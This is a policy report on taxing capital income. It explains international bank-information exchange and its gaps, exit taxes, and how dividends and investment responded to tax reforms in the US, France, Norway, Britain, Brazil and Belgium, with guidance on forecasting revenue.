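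Hiding income abroad was fairly safe for a long time. Tax offices rely on reports from employers and banks but generally couldn't get them from other countries, as Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Tax Enforcement in a Globalized Economy*. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD developed with the G20 countries in 2014, fills much of this gap.

1. The foreign bank asks the investor where she is resident for tax purposes and what her tax number is.
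2. After the end of the year, it reports her name, balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales to its own tax authority.
3. That authority sends the report to her home country by the end of September.
4. Her tax office compares the report with her tax return.

She could mislead the bank by showing it residence papers that she bought from another country, and the report would then go to that country instead. If her tax number is missing or wrong, her tax office may not be able to match the report to her. The report also leaves out what she paid for the shares, so a sale for $100,000 could mean a gain of $90,000 or a loss.

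### Behind a shell company

The investor might instead set up a company in a country with no income tax and have it open the account. Whether her tax office finds out depends on how the bank classifies the company.

| How the bank classifies the company | Who has to report the investor | How she might avoid the report |
|---|---|---|
| Passive company that lives off its investments | The bank, which has to identify the people who control the company | Splitting the shares among relatives so that each stays below the ownership threshold, often 25 percent |
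| Active business | Nobody | Inventing a business |
| Investment entity, such as a managed fund | The entity itself or its manager | Hiring a manager who doesn't ask questions |

The arrangement in the bottom row is a serious weakness because the investor may be paying the person who is supposed to report her. The EU Tax Observatory, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), proposes moving the reporting duty from lightly regulated investment entities to banks, which generally have more reason to comply. According to CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025), the German research institute DIW Berlin found that tax authorities still have trouble identifying the true owners of assets held through companies.

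Ownership registers can help tax authorities by listing a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened these registers to the general public, but tax authorities kept their access. The main problem is that companies usually supply the information themselves. An official who never compares it with bank records won't notice that the listed owner is a stand-in, such as a lawyer's assistant.

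Even an accurate report may not lead to any tax. If the shell company keeps the $12,000, the investor hasn't legally received a dividend. To tax the money, her country needs a rule that treats the income of a foreign company she controls as her own, and that rule has to cover individuals as well as multinationals.

### Which countries take part

When IMF staff suggested higher taxes on capital income in 2024, they were counting on a large network for exchanging bank information. The OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) counts 127 countries and territories that take part or have promised to. Switzerland sent reports to 36 partners in 2018 and 83 in 2025, and the Cayman Islands, Singapore and Panama each sent them to more than 80. Trinidad and Tobago, Jordan and Montenegro have missed their starting dates, and the OECD has no data for Russia since 2022.

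In 2024, governments exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). That is an average of about €76,000 per account, so many of the accounts must belong to migrants, pensioners and other people with ordinary reasons to bank abroad.

The United States has not joined the standard, although it pioneered this kind of reporting. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, foreign banks must report their American customers or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. The United States has exchanged information under FATCA since 2015. In agreements with many partners, it acknowledges that it should send equivalent information in return, but the OECD describes only a political commitment to work toward the necessary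 rules.

The United States sends foreign tax authorities a much narrower range of information than it receives from them. It reports interest on individuals' deposits and some income from American sources, but not account balances or the people who own or control shell companies. If the investor put $50,000 in an American bank in her own name, her tax office might learn about the $2,000 in interest, but it would probably learn nothing if she used a shell company. In March 2025, the US Treasury also exempted American companies from naming their owners in a new federal register.

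Most of the big AI companies are in the United States, which complicates the IMF's proposal. A foreign shareholder in one of them has an ordinary reason to use an American broker, and her government may have trouble finding out about her gains.

### Crypto-assets

The original standard covered banks, brokers, funds and insurers, so an investor could escape it by moving her money into crypto. Governments plan to start exchanging reports under a separate Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework in 2027. Exchanges and brokers will have to identify their customers and report purchases, sales and transfers for each type of crypto-asset. A White House working group recommended in July 2025 that the United States move toward joining.

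An amended Common Reporting Standard explicitly covers electronic money and requires more detail about accounts. According to the OECD, 84 of 124 participants planned to start using it in 2027, and the other 40 wanted up to three more years. RegFollower (2026) reported that 72 had signed the necessary agreement by March 2026.

Crypto will remain harder to tax than a bank deposit. If an investor keeps her coins in a digital wallet that only she controls, no company holds them, so nobody reports them. Suppose she bought coins for $10,000 years ago, kept them in her own wallet, and now sends them to an exchange and sells them for $30,000. The exchange can report the $30,000 sale but not what she paid for the coins, though her tax office would at least know from the report to ask her.

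### What happened to offshore money

Automatic exchange of information reduced deposits in tax havens, though estimates of the effect vary. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden Treasures*, used deposit data from 39 reporting countries between 1995 and 2018 and found that foreign-owned offshore deposits fell by an average of 25 percent.

*Cross-border tax evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens with deposits in other participating countries, where foreigners had less to hide. According to the EU Tax Observatory, the paper found that haven deposits fell by only about 12 percent on this comparison. But its data end in September 2017, the month countries first exchanged account information, so they mostly capture people who moved their money early.

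A fall in deposits doesn't show that anyone paid more tax. The owners might have declared the money, spent it or hidden it somewhere else. The deposit data also can't identify an owner who uses a shell company.

Denmark offers much better evidence. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues matched every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish authorities with data on the whole population's income, wealth and cross-border transfers. They found that some people brought money home, some started declaring foreign income, and some were caught in audits. Bringing money home mattered most. They estimate that automatic exchange cut the tax that Denmark was losing on hidden foreign accounts by about 70 percent.

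Many people expected automatic information exchange to fail, but it has worked in Denmark. Once money is in a Danish bank, the bank reports the income from it every year without help from abroad. However, Denmark already had one of the world's best systems for matching reports to taxpayers. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less.

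Some of the money went where the standard doesn't apply. Casi and colleagues found signs that deposits moved to the United States. Money also moved into real estate, because the standard covers only financial accounts. Using British property records, Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry estimate in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022) that the standard led companies in tax havens to invest £16 billion to £19 billion in British property between 2013 and 2016. If the same pattern held worldwide, about a quarter of the money that left tax havens ended up in real estate.

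Since 2022, Britain has required foreign companies that own land there to name their beneficial owners. More than 20 governments said in December 2025 that they intended to start exchanging property records by 2029 or 2030. The EU Tax Observatory proposes working toward a global asset registry that would connect ownership data across countries.

Direct collections have been modest so far. Governments have identified €135 billion in additional revenue since 2009 through voluntary disclosures, investigations and exchanges of information, according to RegFollower, or about €8 billion a year worldwide. That total excludes the tax that people now pay without being pursued because they expect to be caught otherwise, which may well be the larger benefit.

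### People who leave

None of these reports help much once the investor has moved to another country. Consider the founder with $100 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. If she moves to Switzerland, which generally doesn't tax private investors' gains on shares, and sells there, her old country usually collects nothing. Most tax treaties give the right to tax such gains to the country where the seller lives. (An American founder couldn't do this so easily, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.)

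An **exit tax** treats her as having sold her shares on the day she leaves. At a rate of 25 percent, she owes $25 million on the gain she made while a resident. Her new country should then treat $100 million as her purchase price, so she doesn't pay tax on the same gain again. The tax raises the same valuation and cash problems as a yearly tax on gains.

EU law makes the tax harder to collect from people who move within the EU. In 2004, the Court of Justice ruled against a French exit tax on Hughes de Lasteyrie du Saillant, who had moved to Belgium, because immediate taxation discouraged people from settling in another member state. In a Dutch case two years later, the court allowed countries to calculate the tax at departure and collect it when the owner sells. But the Netherlands could not demand security for the delayed payment, and had to account for later losses if the new country didn't.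 If the founder's shares fell to $60 million before she sold them, and her new country didn't account for the loss, her $25 million bill would shrink to $15 million.

Germany used to let people who moved within the EU postpone its exit tax indefinitely without interest. Since 2022, it has generally required them to pay in seven yearly installments, and tax lawyers dispute whether EU law allows this. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany couldn't demand immediate payment from an entrepreneur who moved to Switzerland, which has its own agreement with the EU on free movement.

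An exit tax also covers only gains that built up before the owner left. Norway, for example, can still withhold tax on dividends that Norwegian companies pay to a shareholder who has moved abroad, but tax treaties usually limit the rate to 15 percent, compared with the 37.84 percent that residents pay.

### Do higher taxes drive the wealthy away?

Norway raised its effective tax on dividends from 31.68 percent in 2021 to 37.84 percent by the end of 2022, and its top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent. The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted more than 30 very rich Norwegians who left in 2022, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Several moved to Switzerland, including the industrialist Kjell Inge Røkke, one of the country's largest taxpayers.

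The timing strongly suggests that tax mattered, but it doesn't show which tax. Until November 2022, Norway canceled the exit tax if an emigrant kept her shares for five years after leaving, and some people may have hurried to leave before the government closed that loophole. People who leave after March 20, 2024 have to pay the tax within 12 years, even if they still own the shares.

Larger studies find that few wealthy people move because of tax. *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024), by Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues, estimates from Danish and Swedish population records that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. In the United States, Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) found that about 2.4 percent of people with million-dollar incomes moved to another state in a given year, compared with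 2.9 percent of the general population. Rich people often have businesses, families and contacts that tie them to a place.

The Scandinavian estimate can be roughly converted to apply to a tax on capital income. On an investment that earns 5 percent, a 1 percent wealth tax takes a fifth of the return. Raising a capital income tax from 30 to 40 percent would therefore cost the owner about as much as a wealth tax of half a percent, and by this estimate about 1 percent of wealthy taxpayers would leave. If those who left were typical of the group, the tax would still raise 32 percent more from the rest than it had raised from the whole group before.

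But the people who leave may not be typical. In a small country with one very successful AI company, the founder could owe more tax on capital income than thousands of other taxpayers combined. A ministry there should look at its largest taxpayers individually instead of relying on an average, and should have an exit tax in force before it announces a higher rate.

### When a simple tax collects more

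Many tax offices can't follow an investor through foreign banks and shell companies, or even match domestic bank reports to tax returns. For them, a final withholding tax may be the best choice. The bank deducts a flat percentage, and the saver doesn't owe anything more or have to file a return. *Building Tax Capacity for Growth and Development* recommends such taxes, and others with few collection points, for countries still developing their tax administration.

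Suppose a country's 12 banks pay $400 million in interest to a million savers. A final tax of 15 percent brings in $60 million, and the tax office only has to check 12 banks. A progressive tax averaging 22 percent would raise $88 million if everyone declared their interest, but only $44 million if people declared half of it. The general rule is that the final tax raises more when

share of income that people declare < final withholding rate / average progressive rate

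Here the break-even point is 15 ÷ 22, or about 68 percent. It is higher if the richest savers hide the most, because most declared income then falls into the lower brackets. The cost of processing a million returns also favors the final tax.

A final tax withheld by banks is less fair, because a cleaner with $20 in interest pays the same rate as a millionaire. Banks can't easily exempt small savers, since someone with large savings could split them among ten small accounts. The tax also misses interest from foreign banks. A government can prepare for a better system by making banks collect customers' tax numbers from the start. Later it can require returns only from people with large capital incomes and credit them for the tax their banks have already withheld.

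The same approach suits dividends, since a few hundred companies may pay nearly all of them. It doesn't suit business profits or rent, because no bank or large company pays them out.

Developing countries received data from abroad on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion in 2024, RegFollower reports. But to join the exchange, they generally also have to build a system for sending data, even though few foreigners keep money in their banks. The EU Tax Observatory wants to relax that requirement for tax offices with low capacity. How well a country can use the data also matters. Research suggests that deposits in tax havens fall about twice as much when the owner's home country has a highly digitized tax administration as when it relies on paper returns.

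### How much revenue better administration brings

The October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* finds that countries at the 67th percentile of tax administration strength collect 1.7 percentage points of GDP more revenue than countries at the 33rd percentile, according to Lawder. In a country with a GDP of $500 billion, that difference would be $8.5 billion a year.

The comparison alone doesn't prove that better administration causes higher revenue. A country with honest courts, large employers and widespread bank accounts will probably have a stronger tax office, but it would collect more tax even with a mediocre one. Higher revenue can also pay for better computers and staff. Low revenue can lead to better administration too, since governments short of money are more likely to reform their tax offices.

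In the IMF working paper *Enhancing Tax Capacity*, Atsebi, Gueorguiev and Nose (2025) try to isolate the causal effect using data on 121 countries from 2014 to 2017 and 2022. They estimate that the same move from the 33rd to the 67th percentile raises revenue by 1.2 percentage points of GDP across all countries, and by 1.7 points in emerging and developing ones. The second estimate matches the *Fiscal Monitor*'s and may be its source.

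An ordinary comparison of changes within countries puts the revenue gain from the same improvement at less than 0.1 points across all countries, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Atsebi and colleagues think this estimate is too low because governments tend to reform when revenue is weak, and because countries rate their own tax offices, often generously.

To get around these problems, the economists use only the part of a tax office's improvement that they can predict from earlier IMF technical assistance. If countries that received more help two to five years ago have stronger tax offices and higher revenue today, the economists attribute the additional revenue to the stronger offices. This works only if the help didn't raise revenue in some other way. A government that invites IMF advisers might also be cutting exemptions or trying harder to collect taxes. The economists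 adjust for changes in tax policy but acknowledge that they can't test the assumption.

Even if the estimate is right, a ministry shouldn't expect 1.7 points soon. The index of administrative strength runs from 0 to 1, and moving from the 33rd to the 67th percentile requires a gain of 0.14. Between 2017 and 2022, only about one country in twenty improved that much, and the median country hardly improved. A country that improved more than three-quarters of the others gained 0.04, which would be worth about half a point of GDP in an emerging or developing economy.

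A tax on capital income would probably get less than a proportional share of that gain. Atsebi and colleagues found the largest gains in taxes on sales and production, including value-added tax, and smaller gains in taxes on income and profits. The total gain was more than twice as large in emerging markets as in low-income countries.

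## Forecasting revenue and how investors respond

Most of a country's capital income can't be collected through a personal tax, however good the tax office is, because it never goes to a resident who owes the tax. A finance ministry that multiplies all capital income by the new rate may therefore forecast three times too much revenue, even if nobody tries to avoid the tax.

### From capital income to taxable income

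In the example country, a shift from wages to profit raised capital income to 50 and left the government 1.5 short. If the government could tax all 50, it would need to raise the tax rate on capital income by 3 percentage points to close the gap. The hypothetical figures below show how little of the 50 might remain taxable.

| Step | Subtract | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | | 50 |
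| Rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes | 8 | 42 |
| Profit that companies keep or pay in company tax | 12 | 30 |
| Payments to foreign owners and lenders | 7 | 23 |
| Payments to pension funds and charities | 4 | 19 |
| Income in exempt accounts or within personal allowances | 2.3 | 16.7 |

Only a third of the 50, or 16.7, reaches residents who owe tax on it. The government would have to increase the tax rate on that income by 9 percentage points to collect another 1.5.

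A ministry has to check what its starting figure includes. Official national income already leaves out what foreigners earn in the country and adds what residents earn abroad, so the foreign step applies only if the 50 is income produced inside the country. National income also excludes capital gains, so the ministry has to forecast those separately from the likely number of sales and their prices. Some of the 12 that companies keep or pay in tax returns to the tax base as capital gains when owners sell shares that retained profit has made more valuable.

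The best recent figures on share ownership are for the United States. In *Who's Left to Tax?*, Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) used Federal Reserve data to work out who held shares in US companies at the end of 2022.

| Owner | All shares | Listed shares only |
|---|---|---|
| US residents with taxable accounts | 27 percent | 28 percent |
| Foreign investors | 42 percent | 32 percent |
| US retirement accounts | 27 percent | 34 percent |
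| Others, such as charities | 4 percent | 6 percent |

In 1965, taxable accounts held 79 percent of all shares, more than they hold today. A forecast based on what a dividend tax raised decades ago would therefore be far too high.

A higher tax on residents' dividends would not change what the other owners owe. American retirees pay ordinary income tax rates on most withdrawals from their retirement accounts. Foreigners generally owe no US tax on gains from selling shares, and treaties often cut the 30 percent US tax on their dividends to 15 percent.

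The 27 percent figure covers shares and leaves out companies whose profit is reported directly on their owners' tax returns. Rent, interest and the profits of unincorporated businesses also go to residents more often than dividends do. One third is therefore a reasonable guess for all capital income, but a ministry should replace it with its own figures.

Share ownership varies widely in Europe. Foreigners held about 58 percent of the value of listed British shares at the end of 2022, and British individuals directly held only about 11 percent, according to the Office for National Statistics. In Norway, households and the nonprofit groups that serve them received about 41 percent of all company dividends in 2005. The next year, after Norway started taxing those dividends, they received 4 percent, according to preliminary figures in Statistics Norway's *Less dividends for households* (2007).

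### Why dividends react more than investment

An owner can postpone a dividend tax by leaving the profit in the company. Whether the tax also discourages the company from investing depends on how it funds the investment.

Suppose a company has $100 of profit left after company tax, and the dividend tax is 30 percent. If it pays out the $100 now, the owner keeps $70. If it invests the money at 5 percent and pays out $105 a year later, she keeps $73.50, which is 5 percent more. Because the tax takes the same fraction either way, it doesn't reduce the return on investing.

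Now suppose the company has no profit to use, and the owner puts in $100 of her own savings. A year later she can take back her $100 tax-free, but she pays 30 percent tax on the $5 of profit, so she earns only 3.5 percent. The tax therefore discourages investment more at young companies that need outside money than at established ones. In what economists call the "new view" of dividend taxes, companies pay for most new investment with retained profit, while in the "old view" they raise the money by selling shares.

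The first calculation assumes that the tax rate stays the same. If the owner expects it to fall to 15 percent next year, she can expect to keep $89.25 by waiting, 27.5 percent more than she would keep today. Few investments pay that well, so even a rumor of a tax change can lead owners to shift a lot of dividends from one year to another.

### The American tax cut of 2003

In 2003, the United States cut its top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent, and President George W. Bush said the cut would help companies build factories and hire people. Company investment rose by 31 percent over the next five years, compared with 34 percent in the five years after the recession of the early 1990s, when there was no such cut.

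Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, compared two kinds of American company to separate the effects of the tax cut from those of the recovery. Shareholders in C-corporations pay tax on dividends. Owners of S-corporations pay income tax on the company's profit each year, whether or not they take it out, and owe nothing more on dividends. The two kinds work in the same industries, and their investment followed similar trends before 2003. Yagan used the tax returns of about 73,000 private companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion.

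Relative to S-corporations, C-corporations paid out 21 percent more to shareholders after the cut, but their investment did not rise. Yagan measured the investment response as an elasticity, the percentage by which investment rises when shareholders keep 1 percent more of each dividend. He estimated it at 0.00, with a margin of error of 0.08. A standard old-view model predicted 0.21 to 0.41. He also found no effect on employees' pay.

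The cut was due to expire after a few years, so companies may have responded less than they would to a permanent one. The sample also leaves out the smallest companies, which are the most likely to need outside money. A tax increase does not necessarily have the opposite effects of a cut. France is especially useful here because it tried both an increase and a cut.

### France raised the tax and then cut it

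Until 2013, French taxpayers could choose a flat tax on dividends instead of the progressive income tax. President François Hollande abolished that option, which raised the top rate on dividends from 36.5 to 40.2 percent for most people who had used it. In 2018, President Emmanuel Macron introduced a flat tax of 30 percent.

*Follow the money! Why dividends overreact to flat-tax reforms* (Bach, Bozio and colleagues, 2024) linked the tax returns of French households to those of the companies they owned. After the 2013 tax increase, households that owned companies received 20 percent less in dividends, compared with similar households in lower tax brackets. After the 2018 tax cut, they received 20 percent more. Listed companies, whose shareholders can't set their own dividends, barely changed their payouts.

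Investment didn't change noticeably after either reform. In 2013, companies mostly saved the money they stopped paying out as dividends, and smaller companies also reported less taxable profit. In 2018, owners withdrew savings from their companies.

A 20 percent fall in dividends was enough to make the 2013 tax increase reduce revenue. An owner in the top bracket used to pay €36.50 on €100 of dividends. After the increase, she paid 40.2 percent of €80, or about €32. The increase would have raised revenue only if dividends had fallen by less than 9 percent.

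*Wealth and Income Responses to Dividend Taxation* (Lefebvre and Zanoutene, 2022) found an even larger reaction among the wealthy. It compared 3,271 households that had chosen the flat tax every year from 2008 to 2012 with 15,609 that had chosen it only in some years. Five years after the increase, dividends in the first group were 44 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the government had lost more than €46 million on these households. Their non-cash financial wealth rose by 19 percent, probably because their companies were keeping the profit. France's general wealth tax, still in force at the time, recovered up to 24 percent of the loss.

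Owners who waited until 2018 to take profits out of their companies paid 30 percent tax instead of 40.2 percent. The government then collected some of the delayed tax, so Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2019), in *What lessons can be learned from capital income tax reforms?*, expected the cut to bring in more than originally forecast. A ministry that looked only at 2018 might conclude that cutting the rate loses no revenue, but part of that year's revenue came from profits that owners had held back under the higher rate.

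One well-known study of France should not be part of a ministry's case. Boissel and Matray (2022), in *Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital*, reported that companies facing a much higher dividend tax invested more because they kept more cash. In a comment on the paper, Bach, Bozio and colleagues (2023) found that the code for a key graph altered some of the results. Without the alteration, they found no clear evidence of extra investment. Boissel and Matray retracted the paper in July 2023, saying in *Retraction* that the code had wrongly changed two estimates by a factor of 1.8 and that this was unintentional. Matray still defends the finding in a revised working paper, *Dividend Taxes, Firm Growth, and the Allocation of Capital* (2022).

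### Norway announced its tax two years early

Norway announced in March 2004 that it would tax individuals' dividends at 28 percent from January 2006, exempting a return on what they had paid for their shares. Dividends had been almost entirely tax-free until then.

Norwegian owners took money out of their companies before the dividend tax took effect. Households' dividends rose by NOK 34 billion in 2005, to NOK 98 billion, according to Statistics Norway's *NOK 100 billion in dividends to Norwegian households* (2006). In 2006, they fell to NOK 6 billion. A revenue forecast based on 2005 dividends, ignoring the tax-free return, would have been about NOK 27 billion, but the 2006 dividends could have produced at most NOK 1.7 billion.

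Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle (2013), in *Are Closely-Held Firms Tax Shelters?*, found that owners took out large dividends and put much of the money straight back into the companies as new share capital, which they could later withdraw tax-free. They also cite an estimate that households reinvested 73 percent of their 2005 dividends in companies. Owners also set up about 16,000 holding companies, mostly in late 2005, that could receive dividends without paying the new tax.

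After 2006, companies kept much more of their profit. Alstadsæter and colleagues compared companies with individual owners to companies owned entirely by other companies, which had less reason to react. At the companies with individual owners, profits and sales grew more slowly, but financial investments and holdings of things like cars, boats and planes grew faster. Some owners seem to have been saving for themselves inside the company or buying things for their own use.

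This is the best evidence here that a dividend tax reduces real business activity, but it is weaker than the American and French evidence that investment didn't change. Norway's reform coincided with an economic boom, which may have helped the two kinds of company to different degrees. It also raised the tax by 28 points, compared with less than 4 in France.

Owners also changed their spending. *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution using Dividend Tax News* (Holm, Jamilov and colleagues, 2025) compares business owners who had been receiving dividends with owners who had not. The dividend recipients spent about 6 percent more in 2004, after the tax was announced, and about 8 percent less once it was in force. The resulting estimate of owners' intertemporal elasticity of substitution is about 1.6, which is high enough to favor Judd's zero rate in the long run.

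### Putting the reactions into a forecast

A ministry can include these reactions with one formula:

new revenue = new rate × old tax base × ((1 − new rate) / (1 − old rate))^e

Here e is the percentage by which the tax base falls when the fraction that owners keep falls by 1 percent. Suppose taxable residents in the example country now pay 20 percent on their 16.7, and the government raises the rate to 29 percent.

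| How people react | Extra revenue |
|---|---|
| Nobody reacts (e = 0) | 1.5 |
| Weak reaction (e = 0.5) | 1.2 |
| Moderate reaction (e = 1) | 1.0 |
| French company owners after the 2018 cut (e = 2.5) | 0.3 |
| French company owners after the 2013 increase (e = 3.2) | About 0 |
| A third of the income reacts like theirs in 2013, the rest not at all | 1.0 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. No single taxpayer sets bank interest or the dividends of listed companies, but the owner of a private company can decide on her dividend after seeing the budget. A ministry should therefore forecast the two groups separately.

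The French numbers would be too pessimistic for a forecast covering several decades because they measure dividends, and the government can still tax profit that an owner leaves in her company. It can do so when she pays the profit out or sells her shares, unless she dies first in a country that doesn't tax accumulated gains at death. How much revenue a higher dividend tax eventually raises therefore depends on how the country taxes capital gains.

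Owners may also relabel their income. *Dividend taxes and income shifting* (Alstadsæter and Jacob, 2015) found that when Sweden cut its dividend tax in 2006, owner-managers reported less pay and more dividends but no more income in total. Raising the tax should push some of that income back into salaries, and a forecast that covers only the dividend tax would miss the resulting revenue from taxes on labor.

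### Britain, Brazil and Belgium

Three recent reforms show what governments have passed or proposed. The rates and thresholds come from the OECD's *Tax policy reforms*, and the revenue figures are estimates by the governments or official forecasters.

| Country | Main change | Who is exempt | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 points more on most dividends, and later on savings income and rent | People within their tax-free allowances | About £2 billion a year by 2029–30 |
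| Brazil | Minimum tax of up to 10 percent on high incomes, and 10 percent withheld from large dividends | People with income up to BRL 600,000 a year | About BRL 34 billion in 2026 |
| Belgium | 10 percent tax on gains from financial assets | The first €10,000 of gains a year | About €500 million a year |

Britain raised its ordinary tax rate on dividends to 10.75 percent and its upper rate to 35.75 percent in April 2026, but left the rate for the highest incomes at 39.35 percent. From April 2027, the rates on savings income will rise to 22, 42 and 47 percent, and the same rates will apply to rental income.

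The change narrows the gap between the taxes on salary and on profit for many small companies. For an owner in the 40 percent income tax bracket whose company pays the lower 19 percent rate on small profits, the total tax on profit paid out as a dividend rises from 46.3 to 48 percent. The total tax on salary, including employer and employee National Insurance, is 49.6 percent.

There are no revenue results yet, because most people who owe Britain's higher dividend tax for 2026–27 don't have to settle their bills until January 2028. The expected £2 billion is less than 0.1 percent of Britain's national income, while the example country's shortfall was 1.5 percent of its own.

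Brazil had not taxed dividends since 1996. Since January 2026, companies have had to withhold 10 percent when they pay a resident more than BRL 50,000 in dividends in a month. Brazil also has a minimum tax on annual income, which reaches its full rate of 10 percent at BRL 1.2 million. An investor who takes BRL 40,000 a month from each of three companies avoids the withholding, but her annual income is BRL 1.44 million, so she still owes up to BRL 144,000 at the end of the year. The law reduces that bill if her companies have already paid close to the full company tax rate.

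Brazil also withholds 10 percent from dividends paid abroad, which the government expected to provide about a quarter of the new revenue. This taxes foreign owners, whom an ordinary personal tax misses, but it could discourage foreign investment.

As in Norway, companies first responded by rushing to pay dividends. Profits earned by the end of 2025 could stay exempt if companies approved the payout in time, and Itaú, the country's largest private bank, announced more than BRL 20 billion in dividends in November 2025. Dividends in 2026 are therefore a poor basis for forecasting later years.

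Belgium had generally not taxed private investors' ordinary gains on shares. Its new tax covers only gains that have built up since the start of 2026, so it will raise little at first. Investors who sell shares from a stake of at least 20 percent pay much less than others. Their first €1 million of gains is exempt, and the rate then rises in steps from 1.25 percent to 10 percent on gains above €10 million. On a €5 million gain, such an investor would owe about €81,000, while one with a smaller stake would owe €499,000. A Belgian founder who sold a successful AI company could therefore pay a lower rate than people who had bought a few of its shares.

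### The wider trend and the reasons governments gave

The OECD's *Tax Policy Reforms 2026* (2026) covers tax changes that 92 countries and territories made or announced in 2025. It confirms the move toward more progressive income taxes, but most of the increases were small.

Several were minimum taxes on people with very high incomes, many of whom live mainly off capital. Japan plans to raise its minimum rate from 22.5 to 30 percent and halve the deduction allowed before the rate applies, from ¥330 million to ¥165 million. On an income of ¥1 billion, the minimum tax would rise from about ¥151 million to ¥251 million. France introduced a 20 percent minimum for single people with incomes above €250,000 and raised a social levy on capital income from 9.2 to 10.6 percent.

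Other governments lowered taxes on investment income. Korea is applying lower tax rates to dividends from listed companies with high payouts from 2026 to 2028. Azerbaijan cut its tax on foreign dividends from 14 to 5 percent, and Bulgaria exempted more investment income.

No government gave AI as a reason for the capital income reforms that the OECD describes. The governments wanted a fairer tax system, more revenue or less relabeling of income. In the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026), Secretary-General Mathias Cormann attributed the pressure on budgets to interest costs, aging populations and defense. The OECD's survey mentions AI in its economic background as a cause of higher investment. The reforms all predate the IMF's advice of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether governments will follow it.

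So far, many governments are becoming more dependent on revenue from wages. High-income countries have, on balance, raised social contributions since 2022, mainly to pay for aging populations. The OECD's *Revenue measures* adds that governments have mostly chosen short-term measures, such as higher tobacco taxes, and are adjusting more slowly to long-term economic change.

### Who pays, and what stood in the way

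Wealthy people receive most of the income these taxes cover. In France, the wealthiest 1 percent receive up to 35 percent of all capital income but no more than 4.5 percent of labor income, according to research that Lefebvre and Zanoutene cite. Workers would share the burden if companies invested less and wages fell. Yagan's results suggest that this effect is small for established companies, at least in the first few years.

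Official statistics can exaggerate how much a dividend tax reduces inequality. Statistics Norway (2008) reported that household incomes became more equal in 2006 because high-income households received fewer dividends. But many of those households still owned the profit through their companies. Science Norway's *Should Norway's richest citizens have paid an additional NOK 50 billion* reports research that counts such profit as income and finds that the richest Norwegians pay 10 to 20 percent of their real income in tax. Taxing all of it would have raised an estimated NOK 52 billion more in 2018.

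The Norwegian government's *The 2006 Tax Reform* is more favorable, crediting the reform with improving redistribution and ending the relabeling of salaries as dividends. Both accounts can be right, because the reform made it less attractive to call a salary a dividend but also gave owners a reason not to pay themselves at all.

Norway's tax had broad political support, partly because the old rules had failed. By 1998, 96.5 percent of the working owners who stood to gain from avoiding the higher tax on wages had arranged their affairs to do so, according to an official report that Holm and colleagues cite. The government also cut the top tax rate on wages, so many owners who lost from the new tax gained from the lower rate.

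Brazil's lower house passed its reform with no votes against. The same law ended income tax for people earning up to BRL 5,000 a month, which made it hard to oppose in the year before an election. But the tax cut used up most of the new revenue, so this way of winning votes would do little to replace lost taxes on wages.

Belgium's coalition included the Flemish socialists, who had demanded a tax on gains, and the French-speaking liberals, who had resisted one. The exemptions for past gains and the low rates for large stakes were among the concessions needed for agreement. Britain's governing party had promised not to raise the main income tax rates on working people. Its finance minister defended the increase by noting that a landlord pays no National Insurance on rent while a tenant pays it on wages.

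The French increase lasted only five years, and owners who kept profits in their companies until the tax fell again saved about €10 on every €100. Norwegian owners who held back profits in 2006 in the hope of a similar cut are so far worse off, because the rate on dividends above the tax-free return has since risen from 28 to 37.84 percent.
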